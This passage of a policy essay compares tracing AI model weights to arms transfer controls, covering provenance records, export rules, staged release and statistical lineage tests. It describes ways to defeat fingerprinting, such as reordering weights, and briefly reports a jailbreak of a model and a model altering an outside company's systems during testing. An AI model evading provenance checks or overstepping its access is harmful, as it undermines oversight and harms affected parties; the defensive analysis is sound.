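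Cursor had a commercial licence to use Moonshot's model through another company, Fireworks, and Moonshot publicly welcomed the use. A contract therefore recorded Composer 2's origins, but customers couldn't see it. Cursor sells Composer 2 as a service and has not published the weights, so outsiders couldn't examine those either. The developer's discovery would have been much harder if Cursor had changed one internal label.

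If Cursor's account is right, Composer 2 would also count as a new model under the EU's one-third test. Training the base took about a quarter of the total computing power, so Cursor's own training used about three times as much as Moonshot's, or nine times the threshold. Cursor would be the model's legal provider, although the model still descends from Kimi.

Some American companies avoid Chinese models, but Cursor's launch announcement didn't disclose that Composer was built on one, Kimi K2.5. If researchers had found a hidden fault in Kimi K2.5, Composer's users wouldn't have known to check for it. A gun manufacturer that discovers a dangerous defect can use its sales records to warn owners, and declaring a model's parent would make similar warnings possible.

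This time, Cursor disclosed that it had used the same Kimi base when it launched Composer 2.5 in May, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). In November, Cursor told two U.S. House committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models, according to a CNBC report cited in Faisal's *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (2026). Disclosure can therefore hurt a company, which gives it a reason to stay quiet when disclosure is voluntary.

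### Four links

Suppose a trace has to pass through four record-holders, and each has a 90 per cent chance of still having the record. If the losses are independent, the chance that the whole chain survives is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66.

If a trace depends on four record-keepers in a row and each loses one file in ten, about a third of traces will fail. For 90 per cent of traces to succeed, each record-keeper would have to keep about 97 per cent of its files.

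| Chance that each record survives | Two links | Four links | Six links |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 94% | 89% | 83% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 53% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% | 12% |
| 30% | 9% | 0.8% | 0.07% |

The bottom row is close to the share of Hugging Face models that name a parent. Real chains should do somewhat better than that row implies, because careful uploaders tend to start from well-documented models. Losses can also be correlated in a harmful way. If one company held three of the four records, its bankruptcy could destroy all three.

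*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) measured actual losses over two links, for copyright notices instead of ancestry. It covered datasets and models with complete licence documents to pass on. Only 27.59 per cent of the models trained on such datasets kept the dataset's notice, and only 5.75 per cent of the applications that used such models kept the model's notice. Multiplying these rates gives a 1.6 per cent chance that a notice survives both steps.

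The same study suggests that habit explains much of this. Of the applications on the software platform GitHub, 74.2 per cent had both the licence text and a copyright notice, compared with 3.2 per cent of the models on Hugging Face. Programmers have long put a licence file in a project's main folder, where their tools look for one. People who upload models usually just pick a licence label from a menu.

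There are two easy ways to make the chain stronger. One is to keep each record in two independent places. If each copy has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, at least one survives 99 per cent of the time, and a four-link chain survives 96 per cent of the time. The other is for each modifier to name the root model as well as the immediate parent. A tracer who only wants to identify the root then needs one surviving record instead of four. Cards that name only the root are good enough for this purpose, though they frustrate researchers reconstructing family trees.

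### Who should hold the records

A central government register would give tracers one place to ask, and its records would survive the closure of any company. But the number of models would make it expensive to run. Erfan and colleagues counted 1,145,805 repositories created on Hugging Face in 2025. If an official spent ten minutes on each, that would take about 191,000 hours, or more than 100 full-time staff, for one platform. If uploaders spent half an hour on the form for each repository, they would spend about 573,000 hours in total. Many uploaders are students and hobbyists who would probably publish elsewhere or not at all.

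A register could be limited to widely used models. Only 3.3 per cent of models had more than 100 downloads, which is few enough to manage. But nobody knows at release which models will pass that threshold, and by the time they do, their uploaders may have lost interest. A national register would also record only part of many models' histories. Casper and colleagues note that open-weight models often go through several rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries, so a tracer would need several governments to use the same names in their registers.

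Privacy depends on whether the register lists models or people. A list of models and their parent models reveals little about people, although some uploaders use pseudonyms for good reasons and a real-name rule would drive them away. A list of everyone who downloaded each open-weight model would be far more intrusive, and everyone on it would be an authorised recipient. It could reveal, for example, who had downloaded a model built to answer questions about HIV or asylum law.

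Platforms are better placed to keep the ancestry records. They already have the field for the parent's name, the uploader's account and the files, and the upload software often has the parent's name because it loaded the parent to start training. If the software filled in the field automatically, a small developer would only have to confirm it.

Platform records can vanish. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its models from Hugging Face, including Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that many derivatives named as their base. Other users re-uploaded copies, but a less popular model might have disappeared, leaving its derivatives with a link to a page that no longer exists.

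Paragraph 13 of the ITI suggests a remedy. Platforms could keep the records while they operate, and a public archive could hold a second copy of each model's hash, declared parents, account name and release date. If a platform closed, the record of its models' lineage would survive. At a thousand characters each, three million entries would take up about three gigabytes. The archive would not need to record who downloaded the models.

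Restricted weights need a different arrangement, because the useful record is the list of recipients. The developer should hold that list, as an American gun dealer does, and answer questions about one leaked copy at a time. The list should have no expiry date, because a leaked file may surface decades later. The developer must also keep the secrets needed to read the fingerprints embedded in the weights. If it goes bankrupt and somebody wipes its servers, the forty hospitals' copies will still carry different marks, but nobody will be able to read them. A rule that sends a failed company's records to the state should cover the secrets as well as the list.

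## Controlling who receives the item

A list of the forty hospitals shows who holds a copy of the weights, but the developer must first decide whether to trust each hospital. Arms exporters make the same kind of decision for every shipment, and the Arms Trade Treaty (ATT) sets rules for making it.

### The exporter's decision

The treaty applies to "transfers", which include exports, imports, transit and brokering. It does not cover a state moving its own weapons abroad for its own use, as long as the state keeps ownership.

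Under *The Arms Trade Treaty* (2013), the exporting state first checks whether Article 6 forbids the transfer. It may not authorise a transfer that would break a Security Council arms embargo or another international agreement it has joined. It must also refuse if it knows, at the time of authorisation, that somebody would use the arms for genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes such as attacks on civilians. If it only suspects such use, it goes on to Article 7.

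Under Article 7, an exporting government must assess the risks before each export. It considers whether the arms would strengthen or undermine peace and security, and whether anyone could use them for serious violations of humanitarian or human rights law, for terrorism or for organised crime. It must also take into account the risk of serious violence against women and children, and consider ways to reduce the risks, such as a joint programme with the importing country. If an "overriding risk" remains, it must refuse the export. The treaty doesn't define "overriding", so two governments can assess the same proposed export and reach different decisions. If worrying information arrives after a government has authorised an export, the treaty encourages it to reassess but doesn't require it to.

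Article 11 deals separately with diversion. The exporter must assess the risk that the weapons will reach unauthorised recipients, and it can respond by investigating the parties, asking for more documents or refusing the sale. A state that detects a diversion must act on it, for example by warning the countries affected.

The usual document for controlling who receives weapons is an end-user certificate, in which the buyer, normally a government, names who will use them and usually promises not to pass them on without the exporter's consent. The Arms Trade Treaty doesn't make certificates compulsory. Under Article 8, the information an importer supplies "may include" them, and Article 11 lists them among the exporter's options. Some exporting countries also send inspectors after delivery to count the weapons.

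### Who has joined

The Arms Trade Treaty has 118 parties, and another 25 states have signed without ratifying, according to its *Treaty Status* page. Solmirano (2026), in *Status of Participation*, gave the same totals in late August. China joined in 2020, but Russia has never signed. The United States signed in 2013, but President Trump renounced the signature in 2019, and the treaty's list now describes it as a country that "no longer intends to become a party".

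*Universalisation* (2026), from the British government conference centre Wilton Park, puts the treaty's coverage higher, counting 86 per cent of the 50 largest arms exporters as parties or signatories. That figure presumably includes the United States, the largest exporter, which is no longer willing to be bound by the treaty. Only seven states joined in the five years before January 2026.

Many parties also fail to report. They must declare each year's arms exports and imports by 31 May of the next year. According to *Status of Reporting* (Nijs, 2026), 61 per cent of the 115 states that owed a report for 2025 had submitted one almost three months after the deadline.

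### How weapons get away

Conflict Armament Research's *Typology of Diversion* (2018) is an unusually detailed account of how these controls fail. The group had recorded 11,093 cases of diverted weapons or ammunition in 23 conflict-affected countries, and could identify the point of diversion in 1,072 of them, just under 10 per cent.

| How the items got away | Cases | Share | What an exporter might have done |
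|---|---|---|---|
| Capture in battle | 321 | 30% | Refuse, or send less, if the army was likely to lose its weapons |
| Loss from state custody, cause unknown | 291 | 27% | Depends on the cause |
| Diversion backed by a state | 236 | 22% | Refuse buyers known to pass weapons on |
| Poor stockpile security | 124 | 12% | Require better armouries before delivery |
| Collapse of a state | 57 | 5% | Send less, and earlier refuse |
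| Unclear | 43 | 4% | Depends on the cause |

An end-user certificate is of little use against the most common cause, battlefield loss, because an army that loses its rifles in battle hasn't broken a promise. Of the battlefield cases, 16 per cent involved items made between 2010 and 2018, so some of these losses happened soon after delivery.

Certificates matter more when a government passes weapons on deliberately. The investigators found 42 apparent breaches, in which 11 states seem to have handed over weapons that six other countries had lawfully exported to them. In another 150 state-backed cases, they didn't know whether a certificate existed, usually because the manufacturer hadn't replied. The remaining 44 state-backed cases came from a single manufacturing country that supplied unauthorised users directly. No export assessment would have stopped those, because the government responsible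 for the assessment was diverting the arms.

Certificates also help investigators after a weapon is lost. In 113 of the unexplained losses, an exporter confirmed that the country where the weapon turned up had signed for it. This established that the weapon had been in that government's custody, though nobody could say how it had left.

The percentages don't describe the illicit trade as a whole. Investigators counted only what they physically examined, in places where fighting had eased enough and the authorities let them in. East Africa supplied 575 of the 1,072 cases and South-East Asia only 13, and the sample excludes ordinary criminal markets in peaceful countries. The known cases were also easier to trace, because old weapons, unmarked weapons and weapons whose suppliers ignore enquiries tend to drop out.

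Case counts also don't reflect the size of each case. Battlefield capture accounted for the most cases but only 3,600 rounds of ammunition, while state-backed diversion accounted for 119,406 rounds, well over half the ammunition in the sample. Only 15 cases involved items made after the ATT came into force, too few to show whether it works.

### One leaked copy is enough

An exporter who makes some bad decisions can still keep many guns out of the wrong hands, because refusing half of the risky shipments roughly halves the number of guns that could go astray. The same isn't true of model weights, because a single copy can be duplicated to supply everyone.

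Suppose that each recipient has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of what it received. In the case of rifles, assume equal shipments and that a careless recipient loses all of them. In the case of weights, one loss is a leak to the whole world. If the recipients' risks are independent, the chance of at least one leak among n recipients is

1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Recipients | Rifles lost per year, on average | Chance that the weights leak within a year |
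|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 1% | 10% |
| 40 | 1% | 33% |
| 400 | 1% | 98% |

Halving each recipient's risk of losing a rifle halves the number of rifles lost, however many recipients there are. With 400 recipients of model weights, halving each one's risk of a leak lowers the chance of at least one leak only from 98 to 87 per cent. A developer therefore reduces that chance far more by having fewer recipients than by vetting a large number of them slightly better.

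Gun exporters can also limit deliveries, for example to 500 rifles a year, and stop them if some of the rifles turn up with a militia. Stopping deliveries doesn't limit the supply of a leaked model, because anyone who has the weights can copy them, but the developer can withhold the next version.

Quantity does matter for the computers that run the model. A trillion-weight model takes up about 500 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. That is far more than an ordinary home computer can hold in memory, so most people would have to rent machines to use it. The 27-billion-weight model in the earlier example takes up 13.5 gigabytes and runs on one good graphics card. Controls on chips and rented computers can therefore limit who uses the largest open models, but not the small ones.

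### Licences and gated downloads

A model's licence is the closest equivalent to an end-user certificate, because the recipient promises to avoid certain uses. A government that breaks its certificate has identified itself and may lose future supplies, yet 11 states seem to have taken that risk. Someone who downloads a model anonymously has nothing comparable to lose. Özcan and colleagues conclude that such licence terms are often hard to enforce and that access to the weights matters more.

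A gated download records who has accepted a model's terms. On Hugging Face, a publisher can require users to log in, share contact details and accept the terms before they can download the files, and can approve requests automatically or one at a time. This gives the publisher a list of first recipients, but it doesn't stop them from uploading the files elsewhere. Many open licences expressly allow this, so an ungated copy of a popular model may be both lawful and easy to find. When such a copy exists, the gate mostly inconveniences honest users and collects their details.

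Approving each request makes more sense for restricted weights, but it depends on every recipient keeping them private. In February 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model to researchers whose applications it approved. About a week later, somebody posted the weights for anyone to download. In January 2024, the head of the French developer Mistral said an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a quantised and watermarked version of one of Mistral's models.

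Counting items on a follow-up visit, as arms exporters do, would not reveal leaked model weights either. An inspector who finds 480 rifles where there should be 500 has discovered a diversion, but a hospital that has leaked its model still has a copy, so a count would find nothing missing. The developer would have to check who can access the files and whether the hospital's network has recorded an unusually large outgoing transfer.

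### The American control on closed weights

The United States has written an export control specifically for model weights but has never enforced it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but according to BIS, it also added a control on the weights of "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", meaning unpublished models with both civilian and military uses. The control went into the export regulations as Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091.

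The control covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted any model whose weights had been published. BIS judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed their risks at the time. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, reasoning that nobody would bother to divert a model when a better one was available for free. This exemption was sensible, but each improvement in the best open model, including one published by a Chinese developer, would release more closed models from control.

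Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

The rule still legally exists, although many commentators have since called it rescinded. Commerce told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the U.S. Congress, that it had only begun rescinding the rule, which would stay in the Code of Federal Regulations until it finished (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). According to the law firm Pillsbury, GAO also treated the instruction not to enforce the rule as itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. In mid-2026, the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026)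 still described the rule as unenforced and not formally withdrawn. A later administration could in principle enforce it, but companies can't plan around a control whose enforcement is this uncertain.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

In June 2026 the US government applied export law to a model in a different way. Gold (2026) reported for CNN, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced*, that Amazon had found what the government called a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5. Fable was the public version of Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

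On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because, the company said, it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice.

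Identity checks would have allowed a narrower response. The law firm Greenberg Traurig now tells the technology companies it advises to consider whether they need to know their users' nationality. A service can make such checks because it deals with the same customers every day, although the thousands of fraudulent accounts in the distillation dispute suggest that the checks are easy to evade at scale. For a download, the check happens only once, as when an American gun dealer has a buyer fill in the form.

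Commerce then allowed some access again. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes from the letter of 26 June, in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that his department had evaluated "diversion risks". He allowed named organisations and their foreign employees to use Mythos. Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity.

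The episode involved much of the procedure for an arms export, with a risk assessment, a list of approved recipients and written undertakings. But the supplier gave the undertakings, rather than the buyer giving them in an end-user certificate. That suits a service, because the supplier sees what customers do and can cut them off.

The order's legal basis was weak, and a customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn it. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009 to 2014, that using software remotely is not an export when no code or technology changes hands. Congress was considering a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that the law didn't already cover it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* takes a similar view of access through a website, but concludes that handing over the weights probably does count as releasing technology.

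American export law therefore gives a tracing scheme a stronger basis for covering a file sent to a hospital abroad than for covering a chatbot. It may not cover published weights, because the export regulations exclude software that is already widely available. The Harvard Law Review essay links this exception to the free-speech protections of the First Amendment, and a ban on publishing weights would probably face a constitutional challenge as well.

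### The review that leaves out open weights

President Trump also signed an executive order in June that set up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models. At a White House meeting on 4 August, officials told leading AI companies that the review wouldn't cover open-weight models. The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that the exemption includes Chinese models, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also report an exemption. Hess adds that the White House had no plans to publish the framework, so outsiders can't check its terms.

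Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that the government wanted to support American open-source AI and that formal regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes open models' exemption from safety checks partly to an industry campaign led by Nvidia, which he says originally aimed to prevent a ban on Chinese open models. He notes that Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 altered an outside company's systems during testing, and that Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version.

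As a transfer control, the exemption has its priorities backwards. The government could stop Fable after release because Anthropic still held the weights. For an open model, the equivalent of an Article 7 assessment is useful only before publication, when one decision covers every future recipient.

Opponents of a review argue that testing an open model is pointless because users can remove its safeguards. MacCarthy answers that closed models can lose theirs too, through fine-tuning or distillation. His answer is only partly convincing, since a company that runs its own model can refuse a fine-tuning job or close an account. It would be better to accept the objection and have examiners remove the safeguards themselves, then measure what the model can do, as OpenAI did with hostile fine-tuning before it released gpt-oss.

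A harder problem is that an American review can't delay a Chinese release. MacCarthy would require both foreign and domestic models to pass the review before being sold in the American market, and would negotiate with China at the same time. The requirement would give Chinese companies with American customers a reason to cooperate, but it would have less effect on a developer who gives the weights away and doesn't need the American market.

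### Hosting platforms and cloud companies

Once a model is public, a government can still act on the businesses that distribute and run it. MacCarthy argues that people who want a banned model would need a platform such as Hugging Face to get it or a cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft to run it, and that an American ban could reach all these companies. Tony Peng, a journalist he quotes, argues instead that weights spread worldwide within minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding American companies and researchers.

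MacCarthy compares Peng's argument with the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. He says governments have banned guns anyway and made the public safer. The comparison holds for harms that come from many casual users. For example, removing a model that produces fake nude images from the main sites and ordinary apps would cut the number of people who misuse it, even if a determined minority kept copies. The comparison fails for harms that a few determined people could cause, such as a serious cyberattack, because a gun ban works partly by making guns scarce and expensive, and a ban on weights can't make a file scarce.

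Platforms already hold the files, so they could still easily compare each upload with a list of hashes and reject exact copies of banned or stolen models. Someone who changes a single weight will get past this check. Catching altered copies requires a lineage test, which takes more work and can be wrong.

Removal is less controversial for leaked restricted weights, because the developer can show that it never allowed publication. It is also more urgent, because prompt removal may prevent most of the copying if the leak is only an hour old. But other sites can host the files, and users can send them directly to each other.

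Cloud companies have more control over the largest models, which most people can't run at home. They can refuse to offer a banned model in their catalogues and can check who rents many of their most powerful machines. But they don't normally inspect the files that customers load onto rented computers, and a customer can rename or encrypt those files. To enforce a ban on rented computers, a government would have to make cloud companies monitor lawful customers much more closely. MacCarthy accepts that facilities abroad are the main gap, so he relies on cooperation with China.

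### Whether staged release solves the problem

Some people reply that transfer controls could apply if developers released models in stages, or only to selected recipients, instead of publishing them all at once.

AI developers have already limited access to some models. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over about nine months, holding back the larger versions while outsiders studied the smaller ones. Anthropic first limited Mythos to a group of partners so that they could secure important software before others had access. Özcan and colleagues propose a more general system of tiers, in which developers open a model further only when they have credible evidence that they can manage its risks.

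The reply is right about the restricted stage, because named recipients can sign undertakings and receive numbered copies. The developer can also learn from what happens and stop before the next stage, roughly as Article 7 encourages when new information arrives. OpenAI decided separately on each size of GPT-2, so withholding the largest model still had an effect after the smallest was public.

The control ends when the full weights become public, even after a staged release. A tier system also binds only the developers who adopt it. Özcan and colleagues point out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

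Staging therefore gains time, which matters mainly until an equally capable open model exists. After that, a leak of the restricted model adds little danger. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If each of the forty hospitals has a 1 per cent chance of a leak per year, the chance of at least one leak before open models catch up is about 15 per cent for a five-month gap and about 52 per cent for a 22-month gap. With ten recipients, the chances are about 4 and 17 per cent.

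These numbers are a reason to keep lists short and gaps long, which commercial developers may not like. A developer can reduce the risk further by keeping the weights and letting the hospitals use the model over the internet, as Anthropic does with Claude. The only copies it can then lose are its own. But some hospitals want the files because they don't want patient records to leave the building. For them, the developer has to either send out forty numbered copies and accept some chance of a leak, or keep the model and take on the risk of holding forty hospitals' confidential data.

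## Identifying a recovered weapon or model

An investigator can use a list of recipients only after identifying the recovered weapon or model. For a rifle, this mostly means reading its markings carefully. If someone has removed a model's name, identifying it takes a statistical test, and how strongly a match counts as evidence depends on how often the test is wrong.

### Reading a weapon

An officer who recovers a gun records its type, manufacturer, model and calibre, and copies every mark on it. The gun's shape alone is rarely enough to identify it. Factories in more than a dozen countries have made Kalashnikov-pattern rifles, and some have used the same serial numbers, so to identify one rifle the officer needs the factory's symbol and usually the year, as well as the model and serial number. Few states mark military weapons so that a non-expert can name the manufacturer, according to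 Small Arms Survey's *Revealing Provenance* (2009). Police can compare the gun with the images in Interpol's Firearms Reference Table.

Conflict Armament Research advises investigators to photograph every recovered item as well as record its serial number. A specialist in another country can then use the photograph to correct an officer who has mistaken a model number for a serial number.

Many older weapons records are too incomplete for a tracing request. The Small Arms Survey checked lists of 27,805 weapons that UN agencies and their partners had recorded in three places between 2000 and 2006. Only 6,945 entries (25 per cent) had enough detail. The share was 30 per cent in Kosovo, 25 per cent in Liberia and zero in the Republic of Congo, which had 1,308 entries. These figures overstate how many entries were usable, because they include some with serial numbers but no model.

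About 2 per cent of traced weapons are counterfeit, and these are harder to detect because their marks look complete. A typed record of a good forgery is identical to a record of the real gun, but a manufacturer may notice the wrong lettering in a photograph.

Anyone can fake a model's identity by editing its page and configuration file. An examiner who distrusts both has to look for intrinsic fingerprints in the model itself.

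### Why comparing the weights directly fails

Training starts from random numbers, so two developers who train the same design on the same text will end up with very different weights. A derivative starts from its parent's weights instead and usually stays close to them. A lineage test measures how much of the parent is left in a model. It can't tell the forty hospitals' copies apart unless the developer marked them, because the copies all inherit the same features from the parent.

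A thief can defeat a direct comparison of two models' weights by reordering the stolen model's internal coordinates consistently in every layer, which scrambles the tables of weights but leaves the model's answers unchanged. Direct comparison measures the cosine similarity of the two sets of weights, which is 1 if they point the same way and about 0 if they are unrelated. When Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) reordered Llama-3.1-8B this way in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, its direct similarity to the original fell to 0.04. The reordering requires no training, so a useful test has to withstand it.

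### Centred residual signatures

Each layer of a language model adds a correction to the list of numbers passing through it. In one part of the layer, a table W_in turns that list into a longer working list, and a table W_out turns the result back into a correction. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, multiply the two:

M = W_out × W_in

If a thief reorders the working list, both tables change but M stays the same. Training also gives M a strong diagonal in every model, related or not, so the next step removes the average of the diagonal:

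R = M − (tr M / d) × I

Here tr M is the sum of the diagonal entries, d is the number of rows, and I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If M has rows (5, 1) and (2, 3), the diagonal averages 4 and R has rows (1, 1) and (2, −1). For each matched pair of layers, the examiner computes the cosine similarity between the two models' R tables, then averages the results across all pairs. A suspect model counts as related if it scores higher than every known unrelated model.

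Thakur and Khoury tested this on small language models of about 30 million weights. Quantised copies averaged 0.999, fine-tuned ones 0.980 and pruned ones 0.937. The lowest score for any derivative was 0.855, after pruning 70 per cent of the weights, and the highest for any unrelated or distilled model was 0.004. They then compared Llama-2-7B with published models of the same size and layout. Its chat version scored 0.995 and Vicuna, another fine-tuned version, scored 0.996. CodeLlama, which had far more additional training, scored only 0.336, but this was still well above the seven independently trained models, which all scored below 0.001.

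The test needs both sets of weights, and the models must have the same number of layers and the same width. Its score is also symmetric, so it can't show which model came first. A thief could present a stolen model as the original unless the real developer can prove an earlier date.

Another weakness is that Thakur and Khoury reordered the working list inside each layer but not the main list that passes between layers. They argue that rotating the main list would break real models, which is true of rotations in general but not of a simple reordering. Tang and colleagues reordered the main list in Llama, and by the formula this should scramble R and push the score towards zero. An examiner could probably undo the reordering by matching columns in the two models' vocabulary tables, but the published procedure does not include this step.

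### Spectral fingerprints

Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, start with something simpler, the overall size of each table of weights:

t(W) = √(sum of the squares of all entries in W)

The test computes t for the same kind of table in every layer, which gives a profile of how t rises and falls through the model. If two models have different numbers of layers, the test stretches the shorter profile to match the longer one. It then correlates the profiles and averages the result over seven kinds of table. Reordering doesn't affect t, so the test should still work if a thief tries it.

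Derivatives scored clearly higher than other models. All 20 pairs with a shared base model scored at least 0.997, and the score stayed at 0.999 or above after four-bit quantisation, merging, or pruning 30 per cent of the weights. Models of different sizes from the same series scored between 0.45 and 0.93. Unrelated pairs averaged 0.31 but reached 0.62, so a score of 0.5 could come from two models in the same series or from two unrelated models.

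The sibling scores were also sensitive to noise. When Chen and colleagues added noise they considered too weak to harm the models, the score for a pair of Gemma models fell from 0.617 to 0.029. They still describe the method as stable under noise, but this holds only for derivatives, not for siblings. Their "over 110" pairs are 57 real pairs plus a noisy version of each.

A companion test estimates how far later training has moved a derivative. It finds the 256 directions in which each table acts most strongly, stores them as the columns of U, and computes

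C = U_Aᵀ × U_B

for models A and B. The singular values of C are the cosines of the angles between the two sets of directions, so 1 means no change. The examiner averages the three smallest values in each layer, then the three lowest layers for each kind of table, then all the kinds.

Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.976 against a version fine-tuned on 5,200 examples and 0.889 against one fine-tuned on 52,000. Four-bit quantisation without any training reduced another model's score to 0.357. The score of the quantised file on the gang's server would therefore be a poor measure of how much training the gang had done.

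### Running the model and watching its layers

Other tests run the suspect model on chosen text and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally. The examiner still needs the weights, or an owner willing to give access to the activations, but the suspect and original models can have different architectures.

Tang and colleagues track how the list changes from layer to layer. For each of 200 secret prompts they record h(l), the list after layer l, and compute

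ρ(l) = |h(l+1) − h(l)| / |h(l)|
δ(l) = ρ(l) − ρ(l−1)
e(l) = |h(l+1) − h(0)|

The bars denote the length of a vector, so ρ is the relative size of each layer's change, δ is how that size differs from the previous layer's, and e is the total distance travelled. Reordering a vector's entries doesn't change its length. After putting the three measures on a common scale, the examiner compares the two models prompt by prompt and layer by layer, and calls them related if the average cosine similarity is at least 0.5.

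Across 56 models from seven families, the method correctly classified all 98 related and all 672 unrelated pairs. It worked much better than centred residual signatures on heavily retrained models, scoring CodeLlama at 0.999 against Llama-2. A version of Llama-2 cut from seven billion weights to 1.3 billion scored 0.88, and a merged model scored about 0.8 against each of its three parents. However, the gap between related and unrelated pairs was narrower, because unrelated pairs averaged 0.25 rather than zero.

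Tang and colleagues also attacked their own test. They trained models to differ from the original while remaining useful, using substitute prompts because an attacker wouldn't know the secret ones. Similarity to the original fell towards −1 on the substitute prompts but stayed above 0.5 on the secret ones. A leak of the secret prompts would therefore ruin the test, as it would an embedded fingerprint.

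In their comparison with three earlier methods, at the same threshold of 0.5, the three wrongly matched 100, 98 and 71 per cent of the unrelated pairs. Modern language models learn similar internal representations of the world, so high similarity between two of them is normal. REEF, the method that matched every unrelated pair, scores 100 per cent in *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (Xu and Sheng, 2026), but the task there was only to rank the true family above the other candidates. A test can do that perfectly and still be useless to a buyer who needs to know whether the true parent is among the candidates at all.

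Xu and Sheng's own method uses the way a model refuses harmful requests. At each layer they average the internal lists for a set of harmful prompts and for a set of harmless ones, and take the difference:

r = (average for harmful − average for harmless) / (length of that difference)

The method averages r over the middle layers and compares the result between models by cosine similarity. It identified the right family for all 76 derivatives of six base models, and eight independently trained models had similarities close to zero. Quantised copies scored at least 0.966 against their base, while merged models went as low as 0.669. A pruned Llama scored about 0.3 against other members of its family.

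Two models with deliberately broken safeguards scored about 0.5, still well above the score for unrelated models. But the test measures refusals, and the people most likely to hide a model's origin are also likely to remove them. The test also compares models coordinate by coordinate, so reordering the model's main list should defeat it.

### Tests that see only outputs

If the suspect runs on somebody else's server, the examiner can only send it text and read the replies. Wu and colleagues use 250 unfinished sentences, such as "The capital of France is", and collect the 20 tokens that each model considers most likely to come next. For each sentence they compute

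J = (tokens on both lists) / (tokens on either list)

and average J over all the sentences. Two lists of 20 that share ten tokens give 10/30, or 0.33. The method needs a service that reveals the ranking of likely next tokens, though the top five work nearly as well as the top 20.

Wu and colleagues tested 32 models from nine families. Unrelated models had an average similarity score of 0.22, and fine-tuned models averaged 0.39 against their base. Models that shared no weights but had trained on identical data averaged 0.48. After a correction for shared vocabulary, these last two averages were nearly equal, at 0.33 and 0.35. The main limit of evidence from outputs is that a high score may mean that one developer copied another's weights, or only that both trained on the same public text dataset.

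The fingerprint works better for drawing up a shortlist. For five models with known parents, the true parent ranked first once and second four times among 33 candidates. When Wu and colleagues removed the true parent, another model from the same developer ranked first in all five cases. Some model always comes first in a ranking, so an examiner also needs a rule for deciding that none of the candidates is the parent.

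After quantisation to eight bits, a model's similarity to the original was 0.92, and after quantisation to four bits it was 0.82 to 0.85. A base model and its instruction-following version scored 0.81, so the test can barely distinguish a four-bit copy from a closely related model.

*Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) adds a formal decision rule. The test gives the suspect and the supposed parent the same prompts and counts how often both produce the same next token. It repeats this with control models known to be unrelated. It declares the suspect a derivative only if the suspect agrees with the parent significantly more often than the controls do, after allowing for the number of comparisons. For example, if the suspect agrees on 620 of 1,000 prompts and the closest control on 500, the gap is more than five standard errors.

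The rule was tested on benchmarks of more than 600 models with up to four billion weights each. Of the models it flagged, 90 to 95 per cent were derivatives, and it found 80 to 90 per cent of all the derivatives. More prompts would make the test more sensitive but wouldn't prevent false matches caused by shared training data. A suspect trained on the same text as the supposed parent may really agree with it more often than the controls do, even if it isn't a derivative.

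Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a way around this in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*. A model memorizes text it saw late in training slightly better than text it saw early. If the developer shuffled the training text at random, only a model connected to that training run should show the same pattern. The examiner estimates the probability the suspect model assigns to each training example and correlates it with the example's place in the training order.

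A tiny correlation is enough to identify a model if there are many examples, just as an owner can detect a faint noise pattern by checking a million weights. Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of models with one to twelve billion weights. In all but six cases, the probability of getting the result by chance was at most about one in 100 million.

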